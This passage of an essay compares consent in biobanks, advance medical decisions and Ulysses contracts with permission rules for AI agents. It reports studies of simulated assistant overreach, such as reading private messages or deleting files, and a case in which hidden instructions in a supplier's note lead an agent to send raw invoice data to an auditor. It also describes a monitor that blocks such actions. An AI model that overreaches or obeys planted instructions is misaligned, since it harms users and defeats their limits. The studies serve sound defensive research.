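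*Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* defines routinised consent as "an unreflected, habitual act". Consent protects people's autonomy because they consider whether a proposal fits their own goals and values, which someone who agrees out of habit hasn't done. The article's example is software installation, where people click "agree" because it is one of the steps to getting a program they want. Users of an agent likewise have to answer permission prompts to get a task finished. Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, and they seem to have treated the prompts as just another step.

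### Choosing in advance when to be asked

Ploug and Holm's remedy is meta consent, which means asking people how and when they want to be asked for consent (Ploug and Holm, 2016, *Meta Consent*). Health authorities would first decide whether any research needs no consent at all. Each person would then go through a list of categories, such as genetic data, commercial research and research abroad, and choose one of four answers for each. They could choose to be asked about every project, to be asked only about projects outside a range they had already agreed to, to allow everything in the category, or to refuse everything in it.

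If a project falls into several categories, the person's strictest answer applies. For example, someone who always allows research on their patient record but refuses commercial research has refused a drug company's study of patient records.

Ploug and Holm hope that people will receive requests only about research that matters to them, and will therefore think before answering. They propose that everyone make these choices on reaching adulthood and be free to change them later. For people who never choose, they suggest reminders or a default of broad consent. Such a default would have the same weakness as the default in auto mode.

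In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) tested whether people could make these choices on a phone. They invited 1,000 members of a Danish survey panel, and 221 completed the app. Answers varied widely by category. For private commercial research, 62% wanted to be asked every time and 15% would always allow it, compared with 30% and 45% for public research. No more than about 4% refused any category outright. Nearly nine in ten thought it important for citizens to have these choices.

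Before users confirmed their answers, the app estimated how many requests their choices would lead to and how much they would limit research. Half the users finished the app in less than four and a half minutes.

The low response rate and the respondents' slightly higher education probably make the app look easier to use than it would be for everyone. Ploug and Holm also measured only whether people felt they understood the choices. More fundamentally, the study ended once people had chosen. Nobody who picked "ask always" then received a series of requests, so the results don't show whether they would have read them, as the case for meta consent requires.

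### Does broad consent expire?

Manson (2019), in *The biobank consent debate*, argues that biobanks have no duty to let donors design their own consent. He compares a donor's wish to do so with a wish for a free laptop, since a biobank could grant either but does no wrong by refusing. A consent system also has to balance donors' interests against those of patients and researchers. Letting each donor choose would not settle disagreement about consent, just as letting each person pick their own tax regime would not settle disagreement about taxes.

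Manson also expects meta consent to be expensive. Even if most donors chose broad consent, the biobank would have to keep the means to contact all of them, because any of them could change their answer. If 30,000 donors wanted to be asked about each use, researchers would have to wait for each donor to respond before using that donor's sample. He admits that he has no reliable figures for these costs.

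Manson's best argument is an analogy with borrowing a camera. If I offer to lend you my camera on condition that you call me before using it in the rain, you wrong me if you take it and ignore the condition, but not if you explain that you will be out of reach and borrow someone else's instead. Manson thinks a biobank that offers only broad consent is like the borrower who goes elsewhere. Donors who dislike the terms can decline, and the biobank can recruit other people.

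Ploug and Holm replied in the same journal, also under the title *The biobank consent debate*. They argued that Manson's account of the costs was incomplete and that his analogy misrepresented how biobanks conduct research. The analogy does seem weak in at least one respect, because a borrower returns the camera after a holiday, while a biobank may keep a sample for decades and find new uses for it.

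In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, Ploug and Holm (2020) raise the related objection that broad consent expires as research methods, purposes, types of data and governance change. For example, UK Biobank's committee began to approve exploratory projects several years after the volunteers had consented.

Manson (2020), in *The case against meta-consent*, used this argument against them. Meta consent includes broad consent as an option, so if broad consent expires, some permissions given under meta consent will too. Ploug and Holm reply that a national consent platform would solve the problem and avoid the costs that worry Manson. They had already proposed regularly reminding people to review their choices, and a shared platform would spare each biobank from building its own system.

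Reminders would help, but a biobank could also send them to donors who were offered only broad consent. The expiry argument is therefore a good reason to renew consent when circumstances change, but a much weaker reason to offer a choice among four kinds of consent. Manson seems right that a biobank doesn't wrong anyone by offering a single set of terms, though Ploug and Holm are right that consent given years ago can't cover whatever the biobank later becomes.

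Permissions for agents may become outdated much sooner than those for biobanks. An agent can discover new tools while it works, and a supplier can change what an existing tool does, so an old allow rule may cover actions the user never considered. Asking again is also easier for an agent product than for a biobank with out-of-date addresses, because the product already has a way to reach the user.

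### The same choices for an agent

The Danish app's "always allowed", "ask always" and "never allowed" correspond to "allow", "ask" and "never" in an agent's settings. People choose an answer for each category before any particular case arises. When several rules match one action, the strictest can take priority, as in Ploug and Holm's proposal.

Simple agent rules lack the app's fourth option, "ask rarely", which lets people agree to a range of uses and hear only about those outside it. In every category, 18% to 24% of the Danish users chose this option. A programmer can get something similar by writing narrow allow rules, but that takes more knowledge than ticking a box.

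An agent's user also gives up more by answering "never". A Dane who refuses commercial research can still see a doctor, but a user who forbids an agent to spend money can't have it book a taxi. "Ask" may therefore look like a safe compromise.

### Eighteen actions and four rules

Ting Yan tested this kind of rule in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The analysis covers 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each received $10 and spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through one day of travel.

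The assistant followed a script of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked it to do, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
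- reading private messages

Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. In the third, participants set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. No option was preselected. In this design, five actions that fit none of these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran automatically.

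| | Approving every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8). Testing several outcomes makes it more likely that at least one difference will look real by chance. When Yan corrected for this, a step added to the original plan, only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable. The tests planned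 in advance found no reliable evidence that the rules saved time or matched people's earlier preferences more closely than model review did.

Participants completed nearly all necessary actions under every design, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do so by refusing everything. Participants also reported feeling equally in control under every design, even though those who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach.

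Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, the model review in this experiment left the final decision to people. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 judge each of the 18 actions beforehand, and it flagged ten, including all seven overreaches. Participants then decided on those ten and allowed nearly half of the overreach. If the model had simply blocked what it flagged, as auto mode's classifier would, no overreach would have run, but three necessary actions would also have been blocked. With so few actions, this is weak evidence about the model's general accuracy, but it shows that the human decisions were the weak part of this design.

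### Most rules left the decision for later

Participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" in all four categories.

These participants saw about seven fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but the rules explain only a small part of the reduction. Five of the missing prompts were for actions outside the four categories. The rules covered 13 actions but settled only about two per person without a prompt.

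The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group, seven for each participant. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Approved prompts therefore accounted for far more of the 148 overreaching actions that ran than badly chosen "allow" rules did.

It is harder to explain why this group approved so much more at the prompt than the others did. Anyone who had forbidden access to private information never saw a request to read their messages, so those requests went to people who were more open to the idea. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, the group still let 60% of the overreach through, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Writing the rules may have reassured participants, or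 a prompt they had asked for may have felt like an expected step rather than a warning, but the experiment did not collect their reasons.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, regardless of what the participant thought of it. But someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and presses "Allow" has given specific consent, which authorizes the purchase. A call to confirm a flight does little if any harm, and all 31 rule-writers who saw the prompt about calling the airport approved it.

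Other approvals are more worrying. Before the simulated day, all participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight examples, some of them much like the later overreaches. The rule-writers saw 56 prompts for actions whose matching example they had answered with "never", and they approved 24 of them. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details, which is a good reason to ask people again. But the prompts gave few details, and a person who had rejected the idea of an assistant reading their private messages learned little from a prompt proposing to do so.

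### How far to trust the result

Yan is the study's only author, and the groups were small. Assignment was also not fully random. The application first assigned people to the three designs at random, but Yan later recruited more people only for the standing rules because that group was short of participants. These late recruits don't seem to have produced the result. Without them, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action and 19.0 points less than model review. But this check included only 16 people in the standing-rules group, so its estimates are less precise.

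The actions were scripted and participants could not lose any money or files, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user would. The day was also short, with 18 prompts, so fatigue had little time to build up. Approving every action might have looked much worse over a long working day. Yan had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no independent review, but participants gave informed consent and the simulation involved no real accounts.

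The three designs differed in several ways at once, including how many prompts people saw and when they made decisions, so the experiment can't show that writing rules caused people to approve more. Its most secure finding, because it doesn't depend on comparing groups, is that these people mostly chose to postpone their decisions when given these four categories.

### When a rule settles something

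Postponing the decision by choosing "ask" is often sensible when one answer has to cover a whole category, such as all spending. Three of the four categories included both necessary and unwanted actions, so "never" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Across the group, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

Coarse categories explain only part of the result. Every private-information action in the script was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of them without hindering the task. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask", while 10 chose "never" and so faced no such requests. Those who chose "ask" approved 32 of the 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages.

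People can sincerely want to be asked and still decide poorly when asked, so how well an "ask" rule protects them depends on how much attention they pay later. With an "allow" or "never" rule, they decide while thinking about the action in general, before a half-finished task gives them a reason to say yes. Even a "never" rule can be unwise, and it offers no protection if the software fails to recognise the action. In a separate test of a program that sorted tools into consequence categories, Yan found that simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

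This is also a problem for meta consent. Ploug and Holm hoped that people would limit requests to the few categories that mattered to them. If people choose "ask" for most categories, meta consent becomes dynamic consent, with the routine approvals it was meant to prevent. The Danish users were more willing than Yan's participants to decide in advance, perhaps because misuse of anonymised health data seems more remote than an assistant spending your money.

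Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them, and estimating how often the rule would interrupt them. The Danish app's estimate of future requests served much the same purpose. An agent could also notice that someone keeps approving messages to one person and propose an "allow" rule for that person alone, for the user to confirm or reject. For reversible actions, the agent could proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels.

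### Showing what a whole workflow does

Even an attentive user will find some prompts hard to answer well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

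This is a practical case of O'Neill's point about descriptions. "Send report.csv to the auditor" and "send the raw invoices to the auditor" describe the same action, but the user would agree only to the first. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that supplies the missing description. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action awaiting approval. It also displays an explanation above the buttons that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the recorded events that support the claim.

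The information comes from a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor labels the file with the origins of everything the agent read to make it. This can produce false alarms, since the agent may have read a document without copying from it, but the monitor won't silently lose track of sensitive data. It classifies each proposed action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record is incomplete.

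In an experiment with 80 volunteers, Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's restrictions. People who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55.0% of the violations. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. The new screen, which organised the same facts as the log around the consequence, reduced it to 24.2%.

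The improvement over the log is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The analysis was exploratory, and only 20 people used each screen. There is clearer evidence that people decide better when they can see the relevant facts at all, though they also take longer. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the new screen, so showing the new screen for every action might bring on fatigue sooner. The new screen also had no advantage over the log for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

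Blocking actions without asking anyone had a much larger effect. In simulated workflows with planted attacks, two small language models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the monitor blocked every action it classified as a violation or as unknown, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. This kind of blocking depends on a complete record of what the agent did, which many real tools may not provide.

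It also depends on the user having ruled something out. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's own restrictions, the monitor caught only 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and its false alarms tripled. General warnings about sensitive actions worked much less well than a specific restriction, such as "summary totals only", that the user had set before the agent began.

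## Advance decisions and circumstances the signer did not foresee

A restriction like "summary totals only" works well partly because the user sets it with one task in mind. People who refuse medical treatment in advance may do so decades before a doctor reads their words, and by then they may be unable to explain what they meant. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (sections 24 to 26), which applies in England and Wales, gives such a refusal the same force as one made at the time of treatment, unless something has happened that the signer did not anticipate and that would have affected the decision.

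### Who can refuse treatment, and in what form

An advance decision is a refusal of a specified treatment that takes effect if the person later lacks the capacity to consent to it. The person must be at least 18 and have capacity when making it. They can use everyday language, and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of "tummy" for stomach. Nobody can use an advance decision to demand a treatment, since patients with capacity have no right to demand one either. But a request would still count as evidence of the person's wishes when others decide what is in their best interests, according to *Advance Decisions*, a barrister's guide to the law (Ruck Keene, 2026).

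When a valid advance decision applies, doctors must act as if the patient were refusing the treatment now, with full capacity. Neither relatives nor doctors who think the decision unwise can overrule it. In one case, Brenda Grant received artificial nutrition and hydration for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle their claim.

The Act does not make a refusal depend on what doctors told the signer. Ruck Keene argues that signers need to understand only a few things, mainly which treatment they are refusing, in what circumstances, and what may happen without it. They should also know that they can change their mind while they have capacity, and that once they lose it, the refusal may bind doctors even if they seem to want the treatment. This is much less than US researchers must disclose when they seek broad consent to store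 a blood sample. The difference makes sense because someone who refuses treatment keeps a claim instead of waiving it. A user who switches on auto-approval for an agent waives claims, so the Act's light requirements are no precedent for giving that user only a brief notice.

The rules are stricter if the treatment would keep the person alive. The refusal must be in writing and state that it applies even if life is at risk. The person must sign it, or direct someone else to sign in their presence, and a witness must sign too. Other refusals can be spoken. A person can withdraw any refusal orally, even a written one, so a refusal of life-sustaining treatment is easier to withdraw than to make.

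These formalities can make a sincere refusal invalid. A man known in court as D, frightened of an upcoming operation, gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing feeding tubes and other invasive treatment if they would only prolong a life of much lower quality. He later suffered severe brain damage, but the letter was not a binding advance decision because nobody had witnessed his signature. Ruck Keene describes advance decisions as "very powerful, but very brittle", and recommends that people also record their values. If the refusal fails on a technicality, that record can still largely settle what is in the person's best interests.

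Doubts about an advance decision are generally resolved in favour of treatment. A doctor is not liable for treating a patient unless satisfied that a valid advance decision applies, and may continue life-sustaining treatment while a court considers the matter. In 2012 a judge declined to uphold a refusal signed by a 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia, because the evidence that she had capacity when she signed it was not clear enough.

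### When a refusal lapses

The Act sets no expiry date for advance decisions, but a date added on a form nearly ended one man's refusal of treatment. XB, who had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes, refused life-sustaining treatment from the point when he could no longer communicate at all. Someone recorded this on a form from the internet with a "valid until" box. When a dispute about his consent reached court, the date in the box was days away and he could not make a new decision. The judge found that a professional had filled in the date without discussing it with him, so the refusal had no time limit. A fixed end date can harm someone who has lost the ability to renew, though Ploug and Holm have good reason to want donors to renew old consents.

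An advance refusal stops being valid if the person withdraws it while they have capacity, later gives someone else legal authority over the same treatment, or "has done anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision".

Judges had reached a similar position before the Act. *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003) concerned a young woman who was born to Muslim parents but became a Jehovah's Witness. In 2001 she signed a refusal of blood transfusions. Two years later, when she was critically ill and could not decide for herself, her father asked the court to permit one. He said that she had become engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to Islam and stopped attending Jehovah's Witness meetings. Mr Justice Munby permitted the transfusion because he concluded that her refusal had rested entirely on a faith she had since abandoned.

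Munby also held that nobody can make an advance refusal irrevocable by requiring written revocation. AE had never revoked hers, but her conduct was enough to set it aside. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* now use a former Jehovah's Witness as an example of inconsistent conduct. The case was fairly easy in one respect, because AE had changed her beliefs while she could still make her own decisions.

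*Re PW* (Poole, 2021) was a harder case. Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with dementia, had signed a refusal of blood in 2001, to apply "no matter what the consequences". In September 2021 she had severe anaemia from internal bleeding and could have died at any moment. She told a doctor she would accept blood to save her life if it was "clean". Half an hour later she refused, adding that she had made her peace with Jehovah. Earlier that year she had asked hospital staff to remove a mistaken do-not-resuscitate notice, apparently without mentioning blood. After an overnight telephone hearing, the judge held that the 2001 refusal was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests.

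Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, had warned that the Act was unclear about cases like this. The other two ways of ending a refusal require capacity, so inconsistent conduct might have been meant to count only if it came before the person lost capacity. Poole held instead that words and actions count at any time. He cautioned courts against straining to find an inconsistency, but said that wavering may show that a decision is no longer fixed.

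Poole's reading avoids the troubling result of ignoring a frightened patient who asks for help. But people with dementia may waver about many things, and some sign advance decisions because they expect to develop it. Mrs W's second answer agreed with what she had written twenty years before. The doctor thought it formulaic, which is a reason to give it less weight, but a person can also keep a long-held conviction as a stock phrase. On Poole's reading, an English advance decision cannot fully bind the signer's later self in the way that Ulysses contracts in psychiatry are meant to.

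### What the signer did not anticipate

An advance decision does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist that the signer did not anticipate and that would have affected the decision. The Act's Code of Practice gives an unexpected pregnancy and new treatments as examples.

Under the Act, a surprise that would not have affected the signer's choice, like the Scottish syringe in Manson's example, makes no difference. Nobody can foresee every detail of a future illness, so a refusal that failed whenever anything unexpected happened would be useless.

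Poole (2025), in *Re AB*, applied the rule to a 43-year-old man with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. About a month before his injury, AB had apparently signed a "living will" refusing life-prolonging treatment if he had "bad brain damage" and was unlikely to recover enough to live without full-time care. Nobody gave the document to his doctors for nearly four months. The hospital trust then continued to treat him, partly because it wrongly believed that he had regained consciousness and might improve.

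Poole thought AB probably had not anticipated that doctors would keep him alive for over a year before anyone settled the effect of his refusal, but was certain that the delay would only have strengthened AB's decision. The refusal therefore applied if it was genuine. Poole left that question to a later hearing because AB's family suspected forgery or undue influence.

This judgment was fairly easy because AB had written that he valued his independence and did not want tubes or machines to keep him alive. Someone who had written only "no feeding tube" would have left much less evidence of what might have changed their mind. When something unexpected happens, a page of reasons helps others more than a short list of refused treatments, even though the list may look more precise.

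The rule can also be abused. If a patient with dementia now seems to want treatment, someone could argue that the signer never anticipated feeling this way and would have decided differently. Ruck Keene recognises the argument but warns that it comes "perilously close to replacing [the patient's] autonomy with paternalism". If every unexpected change of mood overrode a refusal, people could never refuse treatment in advance for a time when they might be confused but content.

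### Do written directives work?

Doctors at a bedside usually have much less to work with than the court in *Re AB*, which had a detailed document, an expert report and a two-day hearing. In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argued that living wills, the usual American term for written treatment instructions, have failed as a policy. For a living will to work, a person has to write one, know what they would want in an illness they have never had, and express it clearly. The document then has to reach the right doctors, who have to understand and follow it.

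Fagerlin and Schneider found weaknesses at every step. Only about 18% of Americans had a living will. In a 2012 British survey that Christie cites, fewer than 5% of people had one, though 70% said they were comfortable talking about death. In the research Fagerlin and Schneider reviewed, almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years.

They would still let some people write instructions, such as patients with strong and specific wishes about a crisis that is close and easy to describe. XB fits this description well because he knew how his disease would progress. Healthy people in their forties usually have to guess what will happen to them, and AB was unusual in describing his future condition so closely.

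*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested whether a directive helps relatives know what a patient wants. The study included 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each paired with the person they would choose to decide for them, usually a spouse or child. These relatives predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. In the control group, relatives had no directive. In the other groups, they first read one the patient had completed, based either on medical scenarios or on general values, and some also discussed it with the patient.

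None of these approaches significantly improved the accuracy of relatives' predictions for any illness or treatment. The relatives had just read the directive, and some had the patient with them, so a directive read ten years after signing seems unlikely to do better. Discussion made some pairs feel that they understood each other better, which could comfort a relative but also make them overconfident. The trial doesn't show that directives are useless, because a clear refusal of blood, for example, can bind a doctor even if it doesn't help anyone predict the patient's other wishes.

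Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked a different question in *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directives followed?* They interviewed 150 patients about whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. The patients disagreed widely:

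| Leeway to override the directive | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

Two of these patients could have signed identical forms, one meaning it as an order and the other as a suggestion. Following every directive strictly will therefore disappoint many patients, while treating them all as advice will wrong many others. The remedy is to ask people how much leeway they want to give their doctors and record the answer. The patients were answering about an imagined illness, but most had years of experience with the treatment in question, so they were better informed than most people who sign directives.

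In 2021 three palliative care doctors, Morrison, Meier and Arnold, criticised the wider practice of advance care planning in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* They cited an overview of 80 systematic reviews, covering more than 1,600 studies, and found no good evidence that planning led to care that better matched patients' goals. They argued that choices near the end of life are rarely simple or predictable enough to make in advance. They would put more effort into helping patients and families when a decision is needed, although they still want people to name a trusted proxy.

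Other doctors disagreed. Curtis (2021), a critical care specialist who had recently learned that he had motor neurone disease, defended planning in *Three Stories About the Value of Advance Care Planning*. Supporters can also point to an Australian trial by Detering and colleagues (2010), *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care in elderly patients*. It randomly assigned 309 hospital patients aged 80 or older to usual care or to help from trained staff in discussing and recording their wishes. Among the 56 who died within six months, staff knew and followed the wishes of 86% in the planning group, compared with 30% in the control group. Relatives of those who died in the planning group also had less stress, anxiety and depression.

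That result is impressive, but it comes from a small number of deaths in one hospital, soon after the planning. The patients and their relatives had less time to change their minds, and faced fewer surprises, than someone who signs a form at 50. The evidence on both sides therefore fits the view that planning works better for decisions that will come soon, especially when it involves skilled conversation as well as a form. It gives much less support to instructions written for a distant and unfamiliar illness.

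### Choosing a person to decide

People can avoid some of this guesswork by appointing a proxy. Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, observes that written directives can be too specific to fit what happens or too general to interpret. A proxy can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. In England people appoint one through a lasting power of attorney, and the proxy can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. The order matters for people who want both, because a later power of attorney over the same treatment cancels an advance decision, while a later advance decision limits what the proxy can do.

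A proxy may try to make the choice the patient would have made, which ethicists call substituted judgement, or may choose what seems best for the patient now. Both are difficult. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* and found that proxies predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time.

A proxy who often guesses wrong still has authority, because it comes from being appointed. A woman who names her brother may know that he will sometimes guess wrong and still prefer his judgement to a stranger's. Sheehan defends broad consent similarly. The many dialysis patients who wanted others to have complete leeway seem to have made a similar choice.

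Like a proxy, a model that reviews an agent's actions assesses each case as it arises, so it can evaluate actions the user never imagined. But auto mode's classifier has a narrower task, closer to that of a doctor deciding whether an advance decision applies. It also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, which makes it like a proxy who hears the patient's instructions and the surgeon's proposal but never sees the test results.

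The model also lacks a proxy's usual source of authority. Patients choose someone they trust, often a person who has known them for decades, while Anthropic chose the classifier and made it the default. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, considers patients who appoint a chatbot to make their medical decisions, including one not trained on the patient's values. Such a chatbot might be a poor proxy, but the patient would at least have chosen it deliberately.

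### Should Margo's earlier wishes govern?

Even a proxy who knows a patient well may have to choose between what the patient once wanted and what the patient now enjoys. The best-known example is Margo, a real patient with dementia whom Andrew Firlik described in 1991. Margo said she enjoyed reading, although her bookmark moved between random pages. She repeatedly painted the same abstract picture and took obvious pleasure in peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and asked whether doctors should obey it.

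In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin argued that doctors should honor a refusal of treatment that a patient signed before developing dementia. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes their life as a whole good. Margo, a patient with dementia, can no longer think about her critical interests, but on his view she still has them. If she had spent her life valuing independence and intellect, doctors who prolonged her dementia would give that life an ending she had rejected. Dworkin also held that respecting people's autonomy includes respecting decisions they made earlier about a time when they could no longer decide, which he called precedent autonomy.

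In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser questioned Dworkin's apparent assumption that most people plan their lives as a coherent whole, since many take things as they come. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and imagine something worse than Margo's contented days. Unlike patients who keep their capacity, Margo cannot reconsider as her illness develops, so following the directive would hold her to her earlier judgment. Dresser would give much more weight to the patient's present experience and welfare.

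Some philosophers go further and argue that severe dementia breaks the continuity of memory, desire and belief that makes someone the same person over time. If so, the signer was making a decision for somebody else. Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, replies that a directive can still bind doctors as a contract does. A life insurance policy, for example, takes effect after the policyholder has died. But an insurer's payment harms nobody, while doctors who obey Margo's directive let a person who enjoys her life die. Dowie also asks readers to imagine that Margo is instead screaming with terror, or soon will be. That would be a stronger reason to withhold treatment, but it makes the case easier than Dworkin's original.

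The English rule on unanticipated circumstances may help separate the cases. Suppose Margo had written that she would not want to live with dementia even if she were happy. She would then have foreseen her contentment, and Dworkin's argument would be at its strongest. If she had refused treatment because she expected fear and misery, she would not have anticipated her contentment, and it might well have changed her decision. Dresser's objection is much stronger in that case, but it remains troubling even in the first, because few people can really imagine preferring a life they now find degrading.

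### A Dutch patient who could no longer ask

Dutch law, unlike English law, permits a written request for euthanasia, which can replace a spoken one when the person can no longer express their will. In 2012 a Dutch woman with Alzheimer's disease wrote that she wanted euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, and that she did not want to live in an institution for people with dementia. In 2015 she revised the document to say that she wanted euthanasia at her request, when she herself thought the time was right.

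The woman later moved into a nursing home with advanced dementia. At times she said that she wanted to die, and at other times that it was too soon. In April 2016, when she was 74, a doctor put a sedative in her coffee with her family's agreement but without telling her. She moved during the fatal injection, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder and argued that she should have tried harder to confirm what the woman wanted. In September 2019 a court in The Hague cleared her because it found that the patient could no longer understand the question. A medical disciplinary tribunal read the directive more strictly and gave the doctor a warning because the wording was not clear enough to act on without interpretation.

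In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the criminal court's decision and cancelled the warning. It held that doctors may use other evidence of the patient's intentions to interpret an unclear directive, and need not follow its literal wording. The directive must still request euthanasia for a time when dementia prevents the person from expressing their will, and the person's suffering must be unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. Doctors must also watch for words or behaviour suggesting that the patient's situation differs from the one described in the request.

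The court was right that every directive needs some interpretation, however clearly it is written. Dougherty's principle of due diligence allows evidence beyond the words, but it would require very strong evidence here, because a mistake would mean an unwanted death. "When I think the time is right" most naturally describes a decision the woman expected to make later. By the time the doctor acted, she could no longer make it, and her remarks conflicted. The doctor may still have understood her correctly, since the earlier document and her family's account supported the same reading. But English law seems wiser to require formal clarity before a document can lead to a death, although some sincere wishes will go unfulfilled as a result.

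### When the person can still answer

Doctors and judges have to work out what these patients would have wanted because the patients cannot tell them. An agent can usually ask its user, so an action the user did not foresee is a reason to ask again. Under the Act, an advance decision does not apply while the person has the capacity to decide about the treatment, and an old approval setting should carry similarly little weight when the user can answer a question about something new. The agent need only ask about surprises that might affect the user's decision, such as finding a colleague's unfinished work in a branch marked for deletion. If the user is unavailable, the agent can usually leave the branch alone and work on something else, whereas doctors treating a patient who is losing blood often can't wait.

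## Ulysses contracts and binding one's later self

After *Re PW*, an English advance decision may lose its force if the person wavers, even after losing capacity. Some people with episodic mental illness want a document that holds even if they later object. While well, they request treatment that they expect to refuse when ill, and they ask doctors to give it anyway. Bioethicists call such a document a Ulysses contract or a self-binding directive. It is a far stronger instruction than auto-approval, which leaves the user free to object. The most similar agent settings are limits that a user cannot lift immediately.

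### From the mast to the hospital

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to add more ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He argued that people who expect to be tempted can act now to change what they will be able to do later. The arrangement has to work through something outside the person's mind, such as a rope, so a firm resolution is not enough.

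Supporters have promoted a psychiatric version since the 1970s, mostly for illnesses that come and go. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, may spend heavily during a manic episode. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explains that social and financial damage often comes before the risk of significant harm to health that compulsory treatment normally requires. In a self-binding directive, the person can ask to be admitted involuntarily at an earlier point, such as when a partner or friend notices certain changes in their behaviour. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

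*Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a dissertation that defends the practice, argues that Ulysses's arrangement with his crew was justified because it protected his autonomy and his plans. It adds that modern contracts differ from Homer's in ways that need further justification. One difference is that the Sirens lived in a known place, so the crew didn't have to judge when Ulysses had lost his reason and could untie him once the island was out of earshot. Another is that the crew only had to tie him more tightly when he begged for release, while hospital staff may have to medicate a resisting patient as well as restrain them.

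Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a case from 1982. A man known as J.S. had agreed to try an experimental drug in a research unit, but refused to continue while he was off his usual antipsychotic medication. The unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, so the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his medication and learned what had happened, J.S. begged for another chance. The lawyer was probably right, even though J.S. lost something he wanted both before and after the refusal. Researchers have their own reasons for wanting participants to stay, and the freedom to leave protects participants from being kept in a study for those reasons. Self-binding is easier to justify for treatment meant only to help the patient.

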